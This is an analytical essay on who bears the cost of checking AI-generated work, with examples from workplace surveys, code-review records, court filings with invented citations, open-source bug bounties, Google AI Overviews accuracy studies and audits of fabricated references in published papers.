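Planted errors can reward the wrong kind of checking even when nobody recognises them as planted. The street-light briefing quoted a real study accurately but applied its savings to a town with cheaper electricity. If the official's employer planted errors by changing figures, she would learn to compare each figure with its source, and she would still approve that briefing. Yin and colleagues argue that planted errors needn't match real ones exactly as long as finding them takes the same checking. That is plausible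 for proofreading, where a careful reading can expose many kinds of mistake, but less so for work in which each kind of error needs a different check.

The model also leaves out false alarms, since its reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. A real reviewer who earns $10 for each planted error caught has a reason to "correct" anything doubtful. The employer could deduct something for each false alarm, but it would need some outputs it knows to be right.

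Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated reviewers, so their results don't show whether real people behave as the model assumes. In the simulations, combining the scheme with a method for choosing which items people should label cost about 80% less than the alternatives on survey data and 70% less on protein data, for the same statistical precision. When the simulated reviewers underestimated the frequency of planted items by a fifth, the scheme did somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives.

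### Workers who choose whether to use AI

Many workers can decide whether to use AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who can do a task himself, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the paper's numerical example, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to him and 26 units more to his employer.

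If he is bad at checking, delegating loses him 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units through a lower success rate but saves him the effort of doing the task. He does the task himself if his effort cost is 1.3 units, and hands it to the AI unchecked if it is 1.5. This small difference in effort lowers his success rate from 75% to 65%. When he delegates, his employer loses 2.6 units and saves 0.45, because it bears only 30% of his effort cost in the example.

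A better AI can make this worse. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating reduces the worker's expected payoff by only 0.7 units. Workers who value avoiding the effort at between 0.7 and 1.4 units switch to the AI, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. They have judged the AI correctly and acted in their own interests, so training them to trust it less would not address the cause.

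One remedy in the paper is to reward checking itself, where the employer can observe it. In the model, this leads more workers to check what they delegate. In practice, the employer may see only a sign of checking, such as an opened file. The machine operators Bainbridge described, who filled in logs without noticing the numbers, could have earned such a reward.

### When careless work becomes easier

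Economists use the term "agency costs" for what an employer loses because it can't directly control how hard people work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, argue that AI can raise these costs by making acceptable work much easier while making careful work only slightly easier. In their model, careful work always succeeds and careless work succeeds with probability *q*. To make care worthwhile, the employer must pay for success at least

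(cost of careful work − cost of careless work) / (1 − *q*)

Suppose a good report is worth $30 to a firm, and careless work produces one 60% of the time. Without AI, careful work costs the analyst $10 of effort and careless work $4, so the firm must pay at least $6 / 0.4 = $15 for careful work. The firm makes $15, and the analyst is $5 better off after subtracting the cost of his effort. AI then cuts the cost of careful work to $9 and of careless work to $1. The firm now has to pay $8 / 0.4 = $20 for careful work, which would leave it with $10.

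If the analyst could gain $3 elsewhere, the firm can instead pay him a flat $4 for careless work, which is enough to cover his effort and keep him. It then expects to make 0.6 × $30 − $4 = $14. The firm chooses this option, although both sides are worse off than before AI. The firm makes $14 instead of $15, and the analyst gains $3 instead of $5. Careful work with AI would have created a total value of $21, compared with $17 for careless work. The firm might prefer to ban AI, but Fahn and colleagues point out that employers often can't stop people from using chatbots unobserved.

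Fahn and colleagues call the careful, well-paid position a "good job" and the other a "bad job". In their formula, 1 − *q* is the chance that careless work fails. If AI makes careless work succeed more often, the pay needed for care rises, as it does when *p* falls. This connects their argument to Bastani and Cachon's, but Fahn and colleagues keep *q* fixed and still find that care becomes more expensive.

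### Evidence from real workers

The closest field test, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had 181 professional recruiters each judge 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua compared their choices with the candidates' test results. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some had an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75%, and the rest had a perfect one or none. The recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was.

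Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI put in less effort than those with the 75% accurate AI, spent less time on each application and made less accurate decisions. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. In Yin and colleagues' simple model, a better AI can also lead to less accurate results. If the reviewer earns $3 per correct output, he chooses an effort of 0.75 with the worse AI and leaves 6.25% of outputs wrong. With the better AI, he chooses 0.45 and leaves 8.25% wrong.

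Dell'Acqua's experiment supports the claim that better AI can reduce effort when the bonus stays the same. It doesn't show how much more an employer would have to pay to restore that effort, because everyone had the same bonus scheme. Both imperfect AIs were also wrong far more often than 1% of the time, the error rate at which the theory predicts very high pay. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), another study of bonuses, reports that a more targeted scheme improved joint performance but that people completed fewer tasks.

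Paying people to check AI outputs carefully may not be enough. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which those with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, says they gave the AI's prediction too little weight and didn't account for often having the same information as the AI. A bonus for accuracy might make them try harder without teaching them how to combine the two judgements.

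*Delegation and Verification Under AI* applies its model to one clinician from the radiology data that Moehring and his co-authors published. On 38 cases, the clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. This fits a worker who gives up accuracy to save effort, but the difference in accuracy is only two cases, and the paper presents the example as an illustration, not a test.

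Employers can also get more careful checking by paying for more review time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. These examiners were not reviewing AI output, but the finding suggests that an employer who cuts review time because AI has improved the drafts should also expect less thorough checking.

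Airport security has used planted errors for longer. Most airports project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags and tell screeners at once whether they caught them. This makes targets more frequent and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Airports need many tests to judge an individual screener reliably, and an employer judging people who review AI drafts would too. If a reviewer sees five planted errors a day and catches half of them on average, he will catch one or none on about one day in five by chance.

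## Checking work passed on to colleagues, courts, reviewers and maintainers

The insurer hired its reviewer, paid him for his time and could plant errors in his queue. Many people check AI output without any such arrangement, because somebody sent it to them unchecked. The sender saves time by leaving the checking to the recipient, who may be a colleague opening a report, a judge reading a brief, or a volunteer who maintains free software and receives a warning about a security flaw.

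Suppose an analyst saves 40 minutes by forwarding a chatbot's market summary to five colleagues without reading it, and each of them spends 15 minutes working out which figures to believe. The firm gains 40 minutes of her time and loses 75 minutes of theirs. Because it pays all six salaries, it has a reason to stop this and the authority to do so. If the five readers work at other companies, her firm gains 40 minutes and loses nothing, and they can do little except ignore her next message. Economists call a loss like theirs an externality, because it falls on people whom the decision-maker does not take into account.

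*AI Debt* (2026) defines AI debt as the accumulated obligation to correct AI-generated work that people produced faster than they checked it. The term comes from "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that make software quicker to write but harder to change later. If a figure in the analyst's summary is wrong, the principal is the five minutes she would have needed to correct it. Once three colleagues have copied the figure into their slides, somebody has to correct four documents and tell everyone who saw them, and that extra time is the interest. The metaphor fits less well in one respect, because the colleagues who end up making the corrections, unlike lenders, never agreed to the arrangement. *AI Debt* therefore distinguishes the debtor from the "burden bearer".

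### Workslop

Researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, popularised the word "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. They define it as "AI-generated work content that masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward (quoted in MacLellan, 2025). According to Gizmodo, they see the main harm as shifting effort from the person who creates the work to the person who receives it.

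Their evidence is an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. The questionnaire described workslop without naming it. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 40% said they had received some in the past month, and that they estimated each instance took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes. Using respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* puts the cost at $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

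These two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the people who receive workslop. Forty per cent of 10,000 employees at $186 a month comes to $8.9 million a year, while applying it to all 10,000 would give $22 million. Averaged over the whole workforce, the cost is about $74 per person a month. At $40 an hour, $186 pays for 4.65 hours, so a typical recipient would deal with two or three instances a month.

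The estimate depends on people's memory of how long a bad document took them to deal with. If they remembered twice the true time, the real cost is half as large. The survey also has no comparison with earlier years, and Axios points out that employees were sending each other poor memos and slides long before they had chatbots. The survey measured only the cost of the bad documents, so it can't show whether a company loses more time to workslop than it gains from AI. BetterUp presents its own product as part of the remedy, which gives it an interest in a high estimate.

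The software company JetBrains asked its staff a similar question in 2026. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that 55% of the 299 people who answered had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and lost an average of 1.6 hours a week to it. In the same survey, technical staff who used coding agents reported a median saving of 10 hours a week, not counting time spent on other people's AI material. If both numbers are roughly right, the agents' users save far more time than their colleagues lose. But team leads were more likely than others to have handled suspected AI material from colleagues (73% against 50%) and reported no greater benefit from AI. JetBrains makes AI coding tools, so its staff may be better at using them than most.

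Senders sometimes add a label asking the reader to check the contents. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work downstream instead of removing it, and 14 complained specifically about such labels. One felt that the sender was "subcontracting the work to ME". A label helps a reader who would otherwise have trusted the document, but the sender could usually have done the check more quickly because she knows what she asked for and where the material came from.

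Some employers have begun to object when staff pass AI output on to colleagues. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports that Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, has complained about staff passing unreviewed AI output to others. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages after receiving too many of them. Business Report's *The rise of 'workslop'* covers further interviews and surveys by the workslop researchers, who found consequences beyond lost productivity. It also notes that companies pressing staff to use AI are helping the problem spread.

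A ban on AI-written messages restricts the tool, but colleagues lose time because senders skip the check. Tangermann also describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had. Under such a supervisor, an employee who checks her AI drafts carefully would do better not to disclose them, and her colleagues would then know less about which documents need a second look.

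### Twice as much code to review

Software companies record who wrote and who reviewed each change, and these records are better evidence than surveys that ask people to recall their hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one company that sells software to other businesses, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

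The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase would have happened without AI. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same months and estimated the gain from adopting and using AI at about 46%.

Because the company had also grown, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The share that received a human-written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 at the end, and the percentages imply roughly the following:

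| What human reviewers did | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

There were 1.5 times as many reviewers as before, and the number of pull requests that people commented on rose by about the same proportion. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and the extra changes got only an approval or no response. AI review tools filled part of the gap, as their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

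None of this measures reviewers' hours. A silent approval may take ten seconds or follow half an hour of reading, so a doubled load could mean anything from much longer days to no extra work. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, but most of that could be time spent in a queue.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the lost reviews didn't matter, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverses the change that caused it, and some faults take years to surface. A flat share of a much larger total also means more reversals. But the company may have been checking too much before. If comments on routine changes rarely caught anything, dropping them was sensible. The records can't settle whether the lost reviews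 mattered.

This company was well placed to correct any imbalance, since it employed both the authors and the reviewers and paid for the tools. Yet it measured merged pull requests, which reflected the faster writing but not the decline in reviewing. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI tools from writing code to releasing software and its use, with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With the full set of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, developers made 180% more commits (small recorded changes), worked on 50% more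 projects and produced 30% more releases (packaged versions for users). In four app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of newly launched apps did not.

The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, since people still review, combine and release the code that AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. Zero would mean not at all. In the standard formula, if the two inputs start with equal weight, doubling AI output while human effort stays the same raises the result by only 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by just 26%.

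Demirer and colleagues infer the bottleneck from the pattern and do not observe anyone reviewing. Developers might also have bundled more commits into each release, or used AI to start projects they never meant to finish. The 30% is therefore consistent with checking holding back finished software, but it does not measure how much of the shortfall checking explains. The two studies also describe different responses to a large increase in new code. Changes wait in line if people insist on reviewing everything, whereas the company in He and colleagues' study let more of them through.

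### When the sender is a stranger

Recipients outside the sender's organisation used to have some protection, because producing something plausible took work. Suppose a software project pays $500 for each genuine security flaw reported, and a careless report has a 2% chance of describing one, so sending it earns $10 on average. If a convincing report takes two hours to write, few people will bother for $10. If a chatbot can produce one for $1, the sender gains $9 on average. If four of the project's volunteers each spend half an hour checking the report, and their time is worth $50 an hour, it costs them $100.

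Ma describes scientific publishing in similar terms. The effort of writing a paper used to serve as a rough filter, and AI has weakened that filter without making papers much quicker to check. Reviewers can keep up only while the time needed to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the total time they have.

Recipients who can't avoid checking work that the sender left unchecked can change the sender's incentives by making work harder or more expensive to send, reducing the reward for sending it, or punishing those who send bad work. Which approach is effective depends a good deal on whether the recipient knows who the sender is.

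### Invented citations in court

Courts know who signed a brief, and opposing lawyers have a reason to check it, since their side gains by showing that a cited case doesn't exist. When a brief cites a precedent that a chatbot invented, they search for it, search again in case they missed it, and then write to the court. Their client pays for this work unless the judge orders otherwise.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has collected such incidents in a public database since April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it held 2,334 cases from the United States and dozens of other countries on 23 November 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK by late October.

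The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, although later discoveries may raise the figure. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is large given the courts' workload.

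Charlotin counts decisions in which a court dealt with material that AI had invented, so his count misses false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It may also overcount, because it includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. A Nebraska case shows how hard the cause can be to establish. On 4 December 2026 the state's Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal brief that cited two nonexistent cases. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough but denied using generative AI for that part, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. Another tracker, by a firm called Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed the case among documented AI incidents.

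The Nebraska court could act without knowing whether the lawyer had used AI. It struck the citations and the arguments that rested on them, referred the lawyer to its disciplinary office and repeated that lawyers must verify what they file, whether or not they use AI. A duty to check is much easier to enforce than a ban on AI, because the court only has to look up the cited cases. But striking an argument also hurts the client, who probably had no part in choosing the citations.

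Judges can also make the sender pay. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who relied on fictitious cases in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. A federal judge removed him from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and paid $2,500 personally. The court spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

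An order for costs compensates the opponent, but it may be too small to make checking worthwhile for the lawyer. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes a lawyer two hours, which she values at $300 in total. If 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and the court or the other side notices 80% of those, a penalty has to exceed $300 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $7,500 to justify the check on its own. The $10,000 order is above that threshold and the $2,500 payment is below it. If better models cut the error rate to 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $37,500. Employers who pay reviewers for accuracy face the same difficulty. Most lawyers, though, probably fear discipline, lost clients and embarrassing headlines more than the fine.

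People who represent themselves are less restrained by those fears, because they have no licence to lose and sometimes no money to pay a fine. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that both self-represented litigants and lawyers had most often used chatbots when they filed invented material. A court can't simply shut out people who represent themselves, because they have a right to be heard.

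Certification duties take effect before any harm is done. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 change to one US state's court rules, under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A dishonest lawyer can sign without checking, so opponents will go on checking. But a lawyer who has signed can no longer say that she didn't know checking was her job, and having to sign may prompt a few people to check. Those who already check only have to add a line of text. The duty rightly applies to specialised legal research software too. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

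The remaining errors may also take longer to find. Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute or two. In Brinsa's example the cases were real, but the quotations from them weren't. After the lawyer learned of this, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate description of what the courts had decided. Somebody has to read each decision to catch that. So if fewer cases are invented, opposing lawyers and judges could have fewer errors to find but spend more time finding each one.

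### Papers and the people who review them

Academic reviewers have no opposing side to help them check a paper and cannot bill anyone for their time. Most are unpaid, and their own careers depend on the journals and conferences they review for. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to judge a manuscript partly by its polish, since clear prose and thorough description suggested months of work. Now one author can produce more plausible papers in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a reviewing round. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. They would then stop giving credit for polish that now takes little effort, but they would still have to trace the claims back to the evidence.

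Recipients can push the work of checking back onto submitters by demanding proof that somebody else has already done it. arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication, did this in October 2025. Its computer science section now accepts survey articles, which summarise other people's research, only after they have passed peer review. Ma reports that arXiv made the change because AI makes it easy to write papers without new results. The site's moderators can now look for evidence of acceptance instead of judging the survey themselves.

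The rule saves moderators' time by passing the work to journals. If a machine-written survey goes to three journals before one accepts it or the author gives up, three sets of reviewers will have read it. The rule reduces the total work of checking only if it discourages people from writing such surveys. It also delays good surveys, which is hardest on authors whose surveys would have been most useful while the topic was new.

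Several computer science conferences limit how many papers one author may submit. If someone has 30 machine-written papers and a conference allows five, its reviewers have 25 fewer papers to check, and a student submitting one paper is unaffected. A limit does little when 30 people each submit one careless paper. It can also hurt senior researchers whose names appear on all their students' work, and a determined author can evade it by putting someone else's name on the extra papers.

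Reviewers can also pass checking work on to others. Ma cites a study reported in *Nature* that found that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. An author who receives one has to answer objections that nobody may have thought through, and the editor has to decide how much weight to give them. Some AI-written papers get past reviewers and editors and bring invented references into the published record. Others receive AI-written reviews, and Kostakos expects that in the long run the system will settle into AI writing papers for AI to review.

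AAAI, a large AI conference, had more than 20,000 papers to review for its 2026 meeting and tried using AI reviews openly alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of the authors and committee members who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Almost half (49.4%) thought the AI had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Respondents rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones. But committee members have to read the AI review as well as the paper, so a thorough review that rarely changes a decision may save them little time.

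### False reports of security flaws

Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers who deal with strangers who use pseudonyms. They can't fine anyone or report them to a professional body. If they ban an account, its owner can open another.

The best-known example is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid bounties for genuine security flaws, more than $100,000 in total for 87 of them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team half an hour each, and sometimes as long as three hours. At one time more than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

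If four people spend half an hour each on a report, those shares mean about 13 hours of work for every real flaw at the old rate and at least 40 at the new one. Volunteers can't skim, because a false report may look exactly like a real one until somebody has traced the code it refers to, and missing a real one could endanger everyone who uses the program.

Stenberg first threatened to ban people who wasted the team's time and to ridicule them in public. At the end of January 2026 he ended the bounty but continued to accept reports. In the example of the $500 reward, a careless sender can no longer expect to earn $10 but still spends $1 producing the report. Ending the bounty also removes the reward for people who find real flaws, although some of them report for the credit or because they use the software.

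By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was reporting that the junk had mostly gone, but that AI tools had become good enough to find many real faults. He was spending hours a day on reports that deserved an answer. The bounty ended and the tools improved so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed to the change. Good reports benefit curl's users, but the same few people still have to check them and fix the faults.

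A project can go further and close the channel, for instance by accepting reports or code only from people it already knows. This takes almost no effort from maintainers and none from strangers, but it shuts out newcomers, and many maintainers started as newcomers.

### What a deposit would do

A refundable deposit is a milder barrier. The sender pays a sum with each report and gets it back if the report is genuine. Suppose the project with the $500 bounty receives 100 reports a month. Most come from careless senders with chatbots. A few come from honest newcomers, who are often mistaken, and from experienced researchers, who are usually right. Both of these groups put $100 worth of effort into each report.

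| Sender | Reports | Chance of being genuine | Average gain without a deposit | Deposit that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 90 | 2% | $9 | $9 |
| Honest newcomer | 6 | 30% | $50 | $71 |
| Experienced | 4 | 80% | $300 | $1,500 |

The last column divides the average gain by the chance of losing the deposit. A newcomer, for example, gains 0.3 × $500 − $100 = $50 on average and loses the deposit 70% of the time, so a deposit of $50 / 0.7, or about $71, would cancel his average gain. Any deposit between $9 and $71 should therefore stop careless senders while still making it worthwhile for honest ones to report.

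If the project asks for a $10 deposit, the 90 careless reports disappear and the volunteers save $9,000 worth of time. But some newcomers will probably stay away for reasons not included in this calculation. They may have no bank card that works abroad, $10 may be a day's wages for them, or they may not trust a project they have never dealt with to judge them fairly. If two of the six give up, the project receives eight reports, which cost $800 to check, and keeps an average of 3.6 deposits, worth $36. The deposit therefore pays for very little of the checking, and nearly all its value comes from deterring careless reports.

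The deposit also causes the project to miss some real flaws. The 100 reports contained 6.8 on average, including 1.8 from careless senders and 0.6 from the two absent newcomers, so with the deposit only 4.4 are reported. The deposit saves $9,200 worth of volunteers' time and $1,200 in bounties, or about $4,300 for each of the 2.4 flaws missed. If an unreported flaw would do more damage than that, the deposit is a mistake, at least for the people who use the software. The volunteers may still prefer it, because it saves them checking time while users bear most of the damage, which is an externality in the other direction.

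This comparison assumes that the volunteers would have read all 100 reports, which would take them 200 hours a month. If they have only 100 hours and can't tell the reports apart in advance, they will read half and find 3.4 flaws on average. With the deposit, they can read all eight reports that arrive and find 4.4. An overloaded project could therefore find more flaws by requiring a deposit, even if it turns away a third of the honest newcomers. The newcomers who remain also benefit, because the volunteers now read all of their reports.

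The range of workable deposits rises with the reward. With a bounty of $5,000, a careless report would be worth $99 on average, so the deposit would have to exceed about $101. Newcomers could in theory accept that, since their average gain would be $1,400, but far fewer of them have $101 to put at risk. Waiving the deposit for a person's first report would protect them, but only if the project could tell who was new, because a careless sender can open a new account for every report.

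The project could instead refund everyone who made an honest mistake. Its volunteers would then have to judge whether each failed report was honest, which includes distinguishing a beginner's error from chatbot output that resembles one. Some senders would dispute the verdict, which would take more of the volunteers' time.

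## False claims that spread beyond the user

People who rely on AI answers can save themselves time in a way that harms others. A project's volunteers do the same when they save time by requiring a deposit for reports, and the deposit keeps out reports that the project's users needed.

Suppose 2% of answers like the homeowner's are wrong, and a $5 check catches 80% of the errors. A wrong answer costs her $200 and costs other people, mainly the neighbour downstairs, $800. Checking saves her an average of only $3.20, so she skips it. But it would save an average of $16 across everyone affected (0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000), more than three times what it costs.

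At these stakes, the check is worth making for society when more than about 0.6% of answers are wrong, but worth making for her only above 3.1%. A better model can move her into the range between the two. If 5% of answers were wrong, she would check for her own sake and protect her neighbour as well:

| Average cost per answer | 5% wrong, she checks | 2% wrong, she doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| To her, including the check | $7 | $4 |
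| To other people | $8 | $16 |
| Total | $15 | $20 |

The better model saves her $3 and costs other people $8. Without any checking, the total drops below $15 only when the error rate falls below 1.5%.

She doesn't have to bear the whole loss to make the right choice. She would break even on the check if she expected to pay $112.50 of the $800, or about 14%.

### Wrong answers at the top of a search page

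Researchers know much more about how often AI answers are wrong than about how many people the wrong ones reach, and they know least about the harm. Google's AI Overviews, which have 2.5 billion users a month according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), are a good example, and several teams have tested them.

*The New York Times* asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to measure the accuracy of Google's AI search summaries. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the resulting article, reports that Oumi searched Google for 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA, a test set with known answers. The summaries answered 85% of them correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model.

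Over the same months, the links became less useful for checking. The share of correct answers that their cited sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. So about 54 of every 100 summaries were both correct and fully supported in October, but only about 40 were in February. In terms of the basic rule, *p* fell while *c* rose for many of the answers.

Google objects that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replies that the scores of Google's models differ by no more than about three percentage points between SimpleQA and Google's corrected version of it. That answers the complaint about mistakes but not the one about typical searches. Oumi also used language models as judges and checked only a small sample of their verdicts by hand.

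How many claims count as supported depends heavily on how much of the source a researcher reads. Oumi compared each claim with the linked passages and found support for 67%. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected the cited pages themselves for a sample of trending US searches. Of 98,020 claims, 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages and another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. An unsupported claim may still be true, so neither study's figures are error rates.

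The *Times* article multiplies Oumi's error rate by Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and arrives at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate gives 51 million wrong answers. But Xu and colleagues found a summary on 13.7% of their 55,393 searches, which would reduce the figure to about 7 million. That estimate holds only if summaries are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA, and it includes summaries that nobody read or believed.

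The summaries can also spread made-up claims. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post in which he came first in a fictional hot-dog-eating championship. When he searched Google a day later for the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, Google listed him first and cited the championship. His invention did no known damage, but a company could use the same method to get itself recommended.

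None of these tests measured harm. *Does the Citation Matter?* cites an audit in which the vast majority of summaries about baby care and pregnancy left out basic medical safeguards. That is more worrying than a wrong date for a museum's opening, but the audit did not cover what parents did after reading the summaries.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Many of these were problems with sources, and 20% of all the answers had major inaccuracies. Because journalists judged the answers and the broadcasters chose the questions, the study doesn't show how many readers came away with a false belief. The Reuters Institute's survey also showed that few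 people use chatbots for news.

### Invented references in published papers

Scientific references are easier to trace, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, and any paper that copies the citation includes it in its reference list. Two large audits appeared in May 2026, and their counts differ widely.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that don't exist. They published their results as a letter to *The Lancet*, which Retraction Watch describes in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). By early 2026, about one paper in 277 contained an invented reference, up from one in 458 the year before and one in 2,828 in 2023. The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references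 in published biomedical papers*.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. They examined 111 million references from three preprint sites and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The estimate extends their data from August to the end of the year.

The difference remains large when both rates are for biomedical papers. HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that Topaz's team found about 51 invented references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were invented in August 2025. With about 51 references in the average paper, that comes to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many as Topaz's team found.

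Topaz and his colleagues judged references one by one, and reviewers who checked a sample found that 91% of the flagged references were invented. But beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, which reproduces part of the letter, notes that this test couldn't show how many inventions the system missed. Their count, the smaller of the two, is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues instead measured how many references they couldn't match to any known work, and attributed the rise since 2022 to language models. This catches inventions that a cautious system would miss, but it depends on nothing else having changed. If authors had begun to cite more material that the databases hadn't yet indexed, for example, the count would include real works.

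*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits and notes that both found invented references increasing and getting past editors or moderators. Smaller studies found the same trend. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as invented, in 14 papers on computing education. It describes such references as relatively rare, though no longer isolated.

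Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Among biology preprints that later appeared in PubMed Central, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so spot checks can easily miss them. If one reference in a list of 50 is invented, an editor who checks five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

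In a statement that HealthDay quotes, Topaz said that other papers were already citing some of the made-up references his team had found. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for research, that match no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists. These entries make later checks less reliable, including their own. They accept a reference as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited a work with the same title, so a made-up reference would pass once enough authors had copied it.

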